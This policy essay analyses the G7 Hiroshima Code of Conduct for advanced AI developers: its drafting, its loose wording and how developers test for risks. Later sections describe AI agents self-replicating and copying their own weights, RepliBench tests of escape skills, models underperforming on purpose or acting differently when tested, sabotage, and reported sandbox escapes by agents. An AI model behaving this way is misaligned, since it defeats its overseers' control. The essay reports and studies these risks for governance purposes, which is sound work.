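# The G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developers of advanced AI

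## Where the code came from and what it is

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven voluntary actions for organizations that build the most advanced AI systems. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also participating) published it on 30 October 2023. The actions include testing systems for dangerous abilities before release, reporting publicly on what the systems can and cannot do, sharing lessons from incidents and protecting models from theft. The code contains no penalties for developers that don't follow it.

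The code is named after the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on advanced AI, which began at the group's summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. The G7 finished the code a little over five months later. That is quick for a text that seven governments and the EU had to agree on, and the haste still shows in places.

### Five months of drafting

Japan brought a proposal on AI governance to a G7 ministers' meeting in April 2016, but its AI safety institute's account of how the Hiroshima process started begins with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (Japan AISI, 2025). GPT-4 followed in March 2023. G7 digital ministers met in Takasaki at the end of April, and the leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May. There the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images and sound. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported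 that the group would cover subjects ranging from copyright to disinformation.

The EU proposed a code on 31 May, ten days after the summit closed, at a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council in Luleå, northern Sweden. American cabinet members and European commissioners meet in this forum twice a year. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, announced that the two sides were drawing up a voluntary code. It would serve as an interim measure until the EU's AI Act took effect, which could be up to three years away, and she expected a draft within weeks, the Associated Press (2023) reported. According to the law firm Covington, Vestager wanted non-binding standards on risk audits and transparency, which the EU and the US would jointly propose to the G7 leaders and which companies could then sign.

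It is less clear how far the Americans had agreed to this. In *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Mark Scott, a Politico reporter who had been in Luleå and had spoken with Vestager at the end of the meeting. She told him that the Commission had written a two-page briefing note by itself and that she had handed it to Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, over lunch. Scott thought the approach was still very much a European one and did not know whether the Commerce Department and the White House would accept it. His caution fits the official record, since the AI section of the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023) does not mention a code. It contains only a decision to give generative AI more weight in an existing work plan and a remark that this would complement the G7's process. So at the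 end of May the code was a proposal that the Commission had presented to the US, and it still needed the G7 to take it up.

In July and August 2023 the OECD, the Paris-based organization of mostly wealthy economies, compiled a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI that G7 members considered most important. (Seven AI companies also made their own voluntary pledges to the White House in July.) On 7 September the G7 digital and technology ministers met online, called a code for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and committed themselves to writing one. They planned to agree on guiding principles first and base the code on them. Their statement listed ten possible principles, most of them short versions of those published in October, such as reporting publicly on what models can do, investing in security and developing watermarks. None of the ten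 covered training data, and the ministers wrote only that they would continue to consider copyright and data protection.

By October the list had grown from ten items to eleven. On 13 October the European Commission opened a survey on a draft that G7 ministers had agreed to put out for comment, announcing it with *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*. Respondents had until 20 October, according to Covington. Japan ran its own consultation from 24 October to 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*, so it was still open when the G7 published the final text on 30 October. Responses sent in the last six days came too late for that version.

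On balance, the text became softer between the draft and the final version, most of all in the new eleventh principle, on data. The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023) gave that principle the heading "Implement appropriate data input controls and audits" and had developers commit to safeguards, before and throughout training, on the use of personal data and copyrighted material. The final version, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, drops the audits, refers in the heading to "measures and protections", and only encourages developers to manage the quality of their data. It also adds the words "where technically feasible" to the seventh principle, on marking AI-generated content. The draft preamble ruled out developing or deploying systems "that violate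 human rights"; the final version omits that phrase but keeps a general duty to respect human rights. A few edits made the text stricter, adding evaluation reports to the information that developers should share and datasets to the things they should secure. Neither version gives reasons for the changes, so we can only guess who asked for them.

The G7 reached final political agreement during a trip to Washington and New York by Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, according to Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023). The G7 published the code on Monday 30 October, ten days after the Commission's survey closed. One sentence in the final principles shows that the text was finished in a hurry. In it, the G7 promises to write a code of conduct "based on the guiding principles below", wording left over from the draft, even though the code came out the same day.

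President Biden signed his executive order on AI on the same Monday that the G7 released the code, according to VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*. The British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park opened two days later. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders said they looked forward to the British summit, called on developers to commit to applying the code, and told their ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year.

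### How the documents fit together

G7 ministers completed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December 2023. It has four parts: the OECD's report from that summer, the guiding principles, the code, and a set of joint projects, such as a competition for ideas to counter disinformation. The G7 leaders acknowledged the framework in a statement on 6 December.

There are two sets of guiding principles, which are easy to confuse. The October set is for organizations developing advanced AI systems. It has eleven headings, each with a short explanation. The code, which is for developers only, uses the same headings in the same order and gives more detail on what a developer should do. The December set is for "all AI actors", including companies that build products on someone else's model and people who only use one. It repeats the eleven headings, to apply as far as they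 fit the actor's role, and adds a twelfth on responsible use, under which actors should improve their own and other people's digital literacy and cooperate in spotting new risks. The October set already included a line that it should apply to all AI actors where applicable, so the December set partly restates the same idea more clearly.

The OECD AI Principles of 2019 are a general statement of values for all kinds of AI. The G7 says its principles and code both build on them in response to recent advances in AI.

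*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) places the code in the middle layer of AI governance, below broad values such as fairness and transparency, which nobody can implement as they stand. The code is one of the documents meant to turn such values into practice, as is the risk management framework that the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023. The paper classes these documents as "soft law", separate from binding law. Following them may help a company prevent harm and show that it acted responsibly, but nothing guarantees that it will follow them.

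### The eleven actions

The G7's own headings are long and full of qualifications. In plain words they come to this:

| Action | What a developer should do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Look for risks and reduce them, before release and throughout a system's life |
| 2 | After release, watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse, and deal with them |
| 3 | Publish what its systems can do, where they fall short and what they are and are not suitable for |
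| 4 | Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society |
| 5 | Adopt and publish policies for governing AI and managing its risks, including privacy policies |
| 6 | Secure its systems against intruders, thieves and disloyal insiders |
| 7 | Where technically feasible, mark AI-generated content so that people can recognize it |
| 8 | Give priority to research on reducing risks, and invest in measures that work |
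| 9 | Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education |
| 10 | Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate |
| 11 | Manage the data that goes into its systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property |

Three technical terms recur under these headings. A foundation model is a large model trained on a broad range of data so that it can serve many purposes. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

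### Whom it is for

The code is for "organizations developing the most advanced AI systems". Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may endorse it. Its actions cover a system's whole life, from design to use, and developers should apply them in proportion to the risk. For example, a laboratory whose model could help someone build a weapon has more to do under Action 1 than one whose model sorts photographs, though the code may not cover the second laboratory.

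It is hard to tell from the text which systems the code covers. It defines "advanced AI systems" as the most advanced AI systems, "including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems", which is close to circular. It sets no threshold for training compute, number of users or test scores. The October draft referred to "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI", and the added "most" narrows the group without saying where it ends. The G7's interest in foundation models is understandable because, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out, people can use them in countless settings and with little skill, which makes their risks harder to map than those of a system with a single job. A loose definition is also less likely to go out of date as models improve, but it leaves each developer to decide whether the code applies to it.

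The code offers "voluntary guidance", which the G7 calls on organizations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". This is the stopgap Vestager proposed in Luleå, now adopted by the whole group. Each jurisdiction may implement the actions in its own way, a necessary concession because the EU was finishing a binding law and the United States had none in prospect. The G7 also promised to develop tools for monitoring organizations, which led to the OECD's reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire.

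### The text since 2023

The preamble calls the code a "living document" that the G7 will review and update as necessary, but the G7 appears not to have revised it by mid-2026. The official text on the *Documents of Achievement* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications still had the 2023 wording in February 2026. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group that follows the process closely, includes a chronology up to spring 2026 that lists no new version. In June 2026, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still presented the 2023 documents as the core of the framework. However, the OECD began piloting a second version of the reporting questionnaire in March 2026.

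The code was meant as a placeholder for more detailed rules, some of which companies and governments have since produced. Three of these are useful for comparison.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework defining the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

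Independent experts drafted the EU code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act makes the underlying duties binding, and a provider can use the code to show that it meets them.

SB 53 is a California law from September 2025 for developers of frontier models. It defines these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

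## How far the code goes beyond principles

Ten of the code's eleven headlines match those of the guiding principles for developers word for word. The exception is the fifth, on governance policies, which in the principles ends with "in particular for organizations developing advanced AI systems". The G7 dropped this phrase from the code, presumably because the code is for those organizations anyway. The two documents differ mainly in the explanations under the headlines, which are more than twice as long in the code.

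The table lists what the extra text contains, the strongest verb the code applies to developers under each action, and the number of phrases, such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible", that leave part of the decision to the developer.

| Action | What the code adds to the principle | Strongest verb | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risks | Seven kinds of risk to look for, testing at several points, documentation | commit | 1 |
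| 2. Problems after release | Bounties, contests and prizes as ways to get weaknesses reported | should | 3 |
| 3. Public reports | Examples of what a report should contain, and a duty to keep it current | should | 2 |
| 4. Sharing information | Shared safety standards, and reporting to the public and to authorities | should | 3 |
| 5. Governance policies | Staff training and regular updates | should | 4 |
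| 6. Security | Four further sentences of measures | commit | 0 |
| 7. Marking content | Research on better methods | should | 4 |
| 8. Research | A list of topics, and encouragement to share results | commit | 0 |
| 9. Global challenges | Work with civil society to choose the problems | should | 0 |
| 10. Standards | A list of fields that need standards | are encouraged | 2 |
| 11. Data | Examples of privacy measures, and safeguards for copyright | are encouraged ("should" only for obeying the law) | 0 |

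The additions are uneven. The explanation under Action 1 grows from about 80 words to about 430, while Action 2 gains half a sentence. In a few places the code is weaker than the principle it elaborates. Under principle 11, transparency about training datasets "should also be supported", whereas Action 11 lists transparency as one of several measures that a developer's data policy "could include".

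### Security and standards, line by line

Action 6, on security, is one of the places where the code adds most. Principle 6 has a single sentence of explanation, which says that security controls "may include" protecting model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets through operational security and access controls. A company can learn from this which assets to protect, but very little about how to protect them.

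The code keeps that sentence and adds four more. Developers should assess their cybersecurity risks and adopt policies and technical solutions to match. They should require staff to store and handle model weights in a suitably secure environment with limited access. They should have a process for managing vulnerabilities and review their security regularly. They should also set up a program for detecting insider threats, "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets".

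That last phrase is one of the better-drafted parts of the code because it provides a benchmark. An auditor with access to the company could check whether it guards its weights less carefully than its other secrets. The principle has no such benchmark. Even so, Action 6 doesn't specify how good a developer's security has to be, or what sort of attacker it should be able to keep out.

Action 10, on technical standards, adds much less to its principle. Under principle 10, developers should contribute to international technical standards and best practices, including for watermarking (hiding a signal in AI-generated content), use them where appropriate, and work with the organizations that write them. The code repeats this and names some fields in which standards would help, such as testing methods, cybersecurity policies and public reporting. It singles out standards that help people tell AI-generated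 content from other content.

The code also softens the principle's wording, from "This includes contributing" to "Organizations are encouraged to contribute". Neither document names a standard, so a company could arguably satisfy Action 10 by sending one engineer to one committee meeting, and could cite "where appropriate" if it never adopted the standard that the committee wrote. The G7 would have had trouble naming a standard in October 2023, but ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, came out that December, and the G7 could have added it to the code since.

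### Verbs and qualifiers

The code never uses "shall", and its only "must" applies to states, which have to meet their obligations under human rights law. For developers it usually uses "should", which appears 29 times in the eleven actions. "Encouraged" appears eight times and applies to nearly everything in Actions 10 and 11. The one exception is in Action 11, where developers "should" comply with the law, as they are already required to do.

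"Commit" is the strongest verb and the rarest. The G7 applied it to organizations only in Actions 1, 6 and 8, and nowhere in the final principles. It mostly doesn't mark the firmest duties. Under Action 1, organizations commit to "devote attention" to a list of risks and to work with others on reducing them. Under Action 8, they commit to conducting and funding research. Action 6, which uses the noun form "a commitment", is the only one that applies the word to something an auditor could check, namely the process for managing vulnerabilities and the regular reviews. Publishing a transparency report is probably the easiest duty in the code to check from outside, but the G7 used only "should" for it.

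It is also unclear who has committed to the code. Action 1 refers to "organizations making these commitments", but the code came without signatures, so the phrase refers to no particular company until one adopts the code. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes the code's actions as eleven commitments, but notes that companies have not signed on to them as they have to some national ones.

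The qualifiers matter at least as much as the verbs. The code's eleven actions contain nineteen phrases like "as appropriate", compared with twelve in the principles, though they are less dense in the code because it is so much longer. This count excludes "appropriate" as an ordinary adjective (as in "appropriate safeguards"), a use that occurs four times in Action 11 alone. It also excludes the general condition at the head of the list, that organizations should follow all eleven actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks".

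The words "as appropriate" weaken a commitment in Action 1: "organizations commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". The list includes biological weapons, and without those two words, a developer that tested a model but never considered them would have broken its commitment. As written, the developer can answer that the risk wasn't relevant to its model. That may well be true, and the makers of a music generator, for example, have little reason to study nuclear proliferation. But the developer decides which risks are relevant, and the code doesn't give anyone else the job of challenging that decision.

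The duty to mark AI-generated content applies "where technically feasible". This is a somewhat tighter condition than "as appropriate", because outside engineers can test and argue about whether a method works, though the answer may change as methods improve.

### Who, what, by when, and how anyone would know

A principle such as "Security is important" states only what matters. A commitment should let someone else find out whether you kept it, so it has to specify who acts, what they do, by when, and what would show that they had done it. For example, "Our company will have an insider-threat program running by 1 March and will publish the auditor's letter" specifies all four.

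The code specifies reasonably well who should act and what they should do. It addresses developers, although its loose definition of advanced AI systems leaves some developers unsure whether it applies to them. What they should do is fairly clear in Action 3 (publish a report) and parts of Action 6, but much less clear in Action 10.

The code sets no dates. It ties a few actions to events instead. Testing should take place "in particular before deployment", and transparency reports are due for "all new significant releases". Elsewhere, it comes closest to a timetable with the word "regularly". Anyone can see whether a company has published a transparency report, but the evidence for most of the other actions is in internal test logs, access records and training schedules that outsiders don't normally see.

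The code has no capability thresholds, meaning test results at which a developer's duties change, such as evidence that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. So none of the eleven actions obliges a developer to stop. Under Action 3, a report should include the results of red-teaming done to judge a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". This implies that some models will be unfit, but the code doesn't define fitness or state what happens if a model fails. It also doesn't name anyone to receive reports. Action 4 mentions "relevant public authorities" but leaves the developer to work out which ones those are. The code has no sanctions, which is normal for a voluntary text. It also has no list of members, so it can't remove a developer as a voluntary scheme with a list could.

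### The one prohibition

The code comes closest to a duty to stop in a sentence of its preamble. There, the G7 calls it "not acceptable" to build or release advanced AI systems in ways that damage democracy, are particularly harmful to people or communities, help terrorists, "promote criminal misuse", or create "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights".

On a plain reading, this is a strong rule. It is not qualified by "as appropriate", and it covers development as well as release. Under this rule, a laboratory that concluded its new model posed a substantial risk to public safety should not go ahead with it.

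In practice, the rule seems unlikely to stop anyone. The code gives no measure of "substantial" and leaves the judgment to the developer, who has usually spent a great deal of money on the model by then. The ban also applies to how a system is developed and deployed, not to the system itself, so a developer can reply that its safeguards make this particular way of releasing the model acceptable, and sometimes it will be right. The EU AI Act, by contrast, bans certain practices by name, such as social scoring, so a regulator can check whether a company engages in one.

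The principles already contained this prohibition, with one different word. Under the principles, organizations should not deploy systems in a way that would "enable criminal misuse"; the code replaces "enable" with "promote". A chatbot that writes convincing fraud emails for anyone who asks enables crime, but its maker promotes crime only by designing or advertising it for that purpose. Almost any capable model enables some misuse, so the G7 may have thought the original wording unworkable, but the new wording excuses a good deal. The prohibition is also outside the eleven actions, so a developer that reports on its practices action by action need not mention it.

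### How the code compares with national rules

Habuka and Socol de la Osa have made the most detailed comparison of the code with the rules of G7 members. CSIS, a Washington think tank, first published their study as a report, *Shaping Global AI Governance*, and a revised version appeared as a journal article in 2025. They chose one document for each of five jurisdictions: Canada's voluntary code for generative AI, the EU AI Act (which covers France, Germany and Italy), Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, a British government paper on safety processes for frontier AI, and the White House commitments. For each of the code's eleven actions, they looked in each document for articles or sections on the same subject.

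Habuka and Socol de la Osa found a match for all but four of the 55 possible pairings. Canada's code doesn't cover research priorities or the use of AI for global challenges, the British paper doesn't cover global challenges either, and the White House commitments have no counterpart to Action 11 on data. They conclude that the Hiroshima code overlaps heavily with what G7 members already have and could serve as "common guidance" for them.

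The documents do overlap, but the comparison records only whether they deal with the same subject, not whether they require the same thing. A binding article of the AI Act and a voluntary American pledge both count as a match. Some matches are generous. A single White House commitment on sharing information about risks appears under three actions, and the EU column for research priorities includes the article that states the AI Act's purpose. Japan's column is complete because the Japanese government copied the G7 principles into its guidelines. Four of the five documents are voluntary, so the study mostly shows that one set of voluntary rules resembles another. That isn't surprising, since the same governments were writing them at around the same time.

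The same comparison also lists measures that appear in national documents but not in the code. The AI Act includes pre-market assessments, registration of high-risk systems and outright bans. The British paper includes "data input controls and audits", a phrase the G7 removed from its draft of principle 11.

### Is the looseness a fault?

The G7 left the code's wording loose on purpose. The Government of Japan (2024) explained in *The Hiroshima AI Process* that "a certain level of abstraction" allowed people with different views to agree. In 2023, G7 ministers declared that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members", and The Hindu took this as a sign that the members did not expect to harmonize their regulations. The code also lets each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way, which is fairly standard for such texts. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*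 (2025) points to guidelines from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which likewise leave members' own laws in force.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa give the best argument for this approach. The EU has a detailed binding law, while Japan, the UK and the US prefer lighter rules for particular sectors, so a detailed code would have conflicted with at least one jurisdiction's law. A company that works in all four faces duplicate costs, which a common reference point could reduce if each government built its own rules around it. Callegari and Alaamer (2025), of the World Economic Forum, make a similar case for the whole Hiroshima process as a flexible framework that can connect different national systems.

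But a common language helps only if the words mean the same thing to everyone who uses them. Two regulators can both endorse "appropriate" testing but have different tests in mind, and the company then has to run both. Habuka and Socol de la Osa see this problem too and want the G7 to add a glossary. They note that nobody has settled whether computing power, training data or the kinds of input and output should determine what counts as an advanced system. They conclude that the code "lacks the material specificity to provide truly effective guidance". I suspect this lack of specificity also helps explain the overlap they found, since broad headings are easy to match.

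Others have also found the code vague. Cleary Gottlieb's *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct* (2023), which came out two days after the code, said it was not clear how companies should comply in practice with the part of Action 11 on protecting sensitive data, or how the code would fit with existing and coming regulation. *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025) found that neither the principles nor the code mentions gender. Readers can infer it from their provisions on discrimination and human rights, but UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics has a whole policy area on it. A developer could test for "harmful bias" under Action 1, never check how its system treats women, and still believe it had followed the code.

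The code's defenders reply to critics that it is rather concrete compared with most statements of AI ethics. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) singles it out for being relatively specific about who is responsible and what they should do. Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, called it "a great achievement" to have included some specifics while keeping everyone in agreement.

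The code is more concrete than a statement of ethics, but that is easy to achieve. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) compared the transparency requirements in six government policies with a list of 100 things a developer could disclose about a model, and criticized such requirements as often imprecise. The G7 code and the White House commitments both call for transparency reports, so the researchers used their list to set out what a report should contain, with the same items for every developer.

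The other defence of the code's loose text is speed. Cleary Gottlieb's lawyers noted that voluntary codes can deal with a problem sooner than binding rules, and that lawmakers can learn from companies' experience with them. This was a good reason to accept a loose text in October 2023, but it is a weaker reason to leave it unchanged three years later, when companies and legislators have written more exact rules on several of the same subjects.

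A loose and voluntary text can still gain some force. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that companies can write it into contracts, courts can consider it when deciding liability for harm, and legislators can refer to it in statutes. They seem to have grown more careful about this, since they wrote in the CSIS version that such documents "wield significant practical influence" and in the journal article that they "can wield" it. The code itself remains non-binding, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), only one international instrument on AI is binding.

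Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose many improvements, including risk categories, standard formats for transparency and incident reports, certification of high-risk systems, repeated audits, and ways for people harmed by AI to obtain redress. Much of this would require another round of negotiation among the G7, but for some of it the G7 could point to existing standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework. Developers would then at least know which document to consult where the code calls for "appropriate" action.

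## Finding and reducing risks before and after release

Three of the code's actions cover how developers look for danger in their own systems. Action 1 covers testing and fixing the problems it finds, Action 2 covers the period after release, and Action 5 covers the written policies behind both. By late 2026, developers could point to plenty of work under all three, some of it well beyond the code's provisions, but it is harder to say what would count as falling short.

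### What a developer should do under Action 1

Under Action 1, a company training a new language model, for example, should look for risks while building the model and for as long as people use it. Its own staff and independent outsiders should both test the model at several checkpoints, using several methods such as red-teaming. The code stresses the period before release but doesn't list specific checkpoints. Sensible ones would be partway through training, at the end of it, and whenever the company gives the model a new tool such as a web browser.

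The tests should also take place in "secure environments". In practice this usually means a sandbox, a sealed-off set of computers from which the model can't reach the outside world. This requirement looks more important since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's models have also got out of supposedly sealed tests and into other organizations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

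When a test reveals a problem, the company should apply "appropriate mitigation". It might train the model to refuse certain requests, add a filter, or restrict who can use it. The company should also "seek to enable traceability" of datasets, processes and decisions. If a tester finds that the model gives good advice on nerve agents, the company should be able to trace which training data the model learned this from, who approved the data, and what was changed afterwards. The company should record the tests and fixes in technical documentation and keep it up to date.

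### The seven risks

The code lists seven kinds of risk that testers should consider "as appropriate". The examples in the table don't come from the code.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A chatbot helps someone with no laboratory training to grow a dangerous virus |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | A model finds an unknown flaw in hospital software and writes a program to exploit it |
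| Health and safety, including through tools the system operates | An agent with access to a waterworks sets the wrong chlorine dose |
| Self-replication, and models that train other models | An agent rents a server, copies its weights there and keeps running after its operator shuts down the original |
| Harm to individuals and communities, such as bias and breaches of the law | A model that sorts job applications ranks women below men with the same record |
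| Threats to democratic values and human rights | A campaign uses a model to write thousands of false posts about where to vote |
| Chain reactions | Trading agents at many banks run on the same model, misread the same news and all sell at once |

Weapons knowledge, hacking and self-replication are abilities that developers can test for before release. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an experiment in which people without scientific training wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used AI models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing feasible instructions than those who had only the internet. In the institute's hacking tests, models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks in 2025, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. The code doesn't necessarily require a developer that finds such hacking skills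 to remove them, because they can also help defenders.

Disinformation is harder to test for in advance because the harm depends on what people do with the system. The institute found that larger models were better at changing people's minds about political issues. But when it compared people who researched political questions with a chatbot to people who searched the internet themselves, both groups' knowledge improved by almost the same amount. A developer that tested only for persuasiveness would have expected more harm than this experiment found.

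The chain-reaction clause is the oddest of the seven. It covers an event whose effects could spread to "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". A "domain activity" is presumably a sector such as banking. The words "up to" set a maximum where a minimum would make more sense, since the G7 can hardly have meant to exclude a national disaster. The clause also describes how harm spreads rather than what causes it, so any of the other six risks could set off a chain reaction.

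Risks from interacting AI agents are especially hard to test for. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results are less reliable when researchers test several interacting agents instead of one model. A single developer also can't see how its model will interact with other developers' models. The code partly allows for this, since developers commit to work with others on "systemic risks", but it doesn't specify with whom.

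Action 1's list of seven risks has no entry for a model that hides its abilities or works against the people running it. The closest entry is self-replication. By 2026 developers were treating concealment and sabotage by models as risks in their own right, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate threshold for AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later on. Action 1's general duty to identify risks is broad enough to include such behavior, but its specific commitments cover only the seven listed risks. A developer that never tested for sabotage could therefore still say it had kept those commitments.

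### Testing for self-replication

The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023, and its work on self-replication is a good example of the external testing that Action 1 calls for. Its RepliBench evaluations test the skills a model would need to replicate itself, rather than asking it to escape. The 20 evaluations cover four steps: obtaining its own weights, obtaining computing power, copying itself onto the new machines, and staying there. In one task the model has to buy computing time from a cloud provider, and in another it has to pass the identity checks that financial services run on new customers. The models worked in a sandbox, with simulated versions of banks and cloud companies where possible.

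The institute used 11 of the 20 evaluations in its December 2025 trends report. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

This doesn't mean those two models had a 60% chance of escaping, because a real escape would require a model to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing, and the tasks were simplified versions of those steps. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves and staying in place. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being prompted.

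The test is more informative when models fail. When the AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, it explained that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate itself, so a developer can cite a low score as evidence of safety. That argument was easy to make when models scored 5%, but at 60% a developer needs a different one, such as that its safeguards would stop the model or that the later steps are still too hard. The figures are over a year old, and developers have since released considerably more capable models.

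Models may not show their full abilities in tests. The institute confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when told to. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs of models doing this unprompted and found none, although in a few cases a model recognized that it was in a test and behaved differently. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings in which a model was tested.

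The report is also limited as evidence of compliance with the code. It doesn't identify the two models that passed 60%, because the institute set out to describe trends, not to compare developers. The report shows that independent testing for self-replication happens, but not which companies responded to the results, or how.

### Watching systems after release

Under Action 2, developers should monitor their systems after release for weaknesses, incidents, new risks and misuse, and act on what they find. The code encourages them to let users and other outsiders report problems, for example by paying bounties to people who find flaws and disclose them responsibly. It also encourages developers to keep records of reported incidents.

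For example, the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps for its policy includes a description from October 2024 of several planned layers of protection. One set of filters checks requests and answers as they pass through. A second, slower set looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, with a small, cheap model scanning conversations and passing suspicious ones to a stronger model. If the monitoring or a bounty hunter turns up a new jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards), staff fix the weakness and retrain the filters. Those plans were non-binding, but in the 2026 policy Anthropic promises to maintain protections that include filters, bounties and red-teaming.

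Anthropic also set itself a target in that policy. Once its models can greatly speed up AI research, its own red-teamers should be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programs combined. This target is demanding, and Anthropic could measure it. Action 2 sets no comparable target, so a developer would technically have a mechanism for reporting vulnerabilities even if nobody read the reports.

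Developers have good reason to keep looking for risks after release. The AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, though some safeguards are much harder to break than others. For some types of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as to break those of another model released six months earlier.

Action 2 fits models that run on the developer's own servers much better than models that anyone can download. When a company publishes a model's weights, people can run it on their own machines, where the company can't see what they ask, and they can quickly and cheaply remove its safeguards. The company can still offer bounties and fix the next version, but it can't recall the copies people already have. The code has no separate provision for such models, so their developers have to put more of the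 work into testing before release, while they can still decide not to publish the weights.

### Letting evaluators inside

Outside testers have often had to judge a finished model shortly before its release. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so they could examine models during training, check whether the company followed its own safety practices, and report incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. At the end of the month, at the White House, executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

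Anthropic named its first evaluator within a week. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that a team led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

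Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, raised the question of what "independent" means. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on the day of the announcement with some minimum conditions. Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payments that depend on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation directly. Accenture would pass under Action 1 because the code calls for independent testing without defining independence.

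METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, has a stronger claim to independence. It takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it was in talks to do part of the work at Anthropic with its own funds. But critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people have the skills to do this work, and many of them know each other, so a very strict definition of independence might leave nobody to hire.

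OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors will get access to some of what OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs.

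That is less access than an employee has. Many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi agreed, although he welcomed the choice of assessors. Under Apollo's publication terms, which he quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

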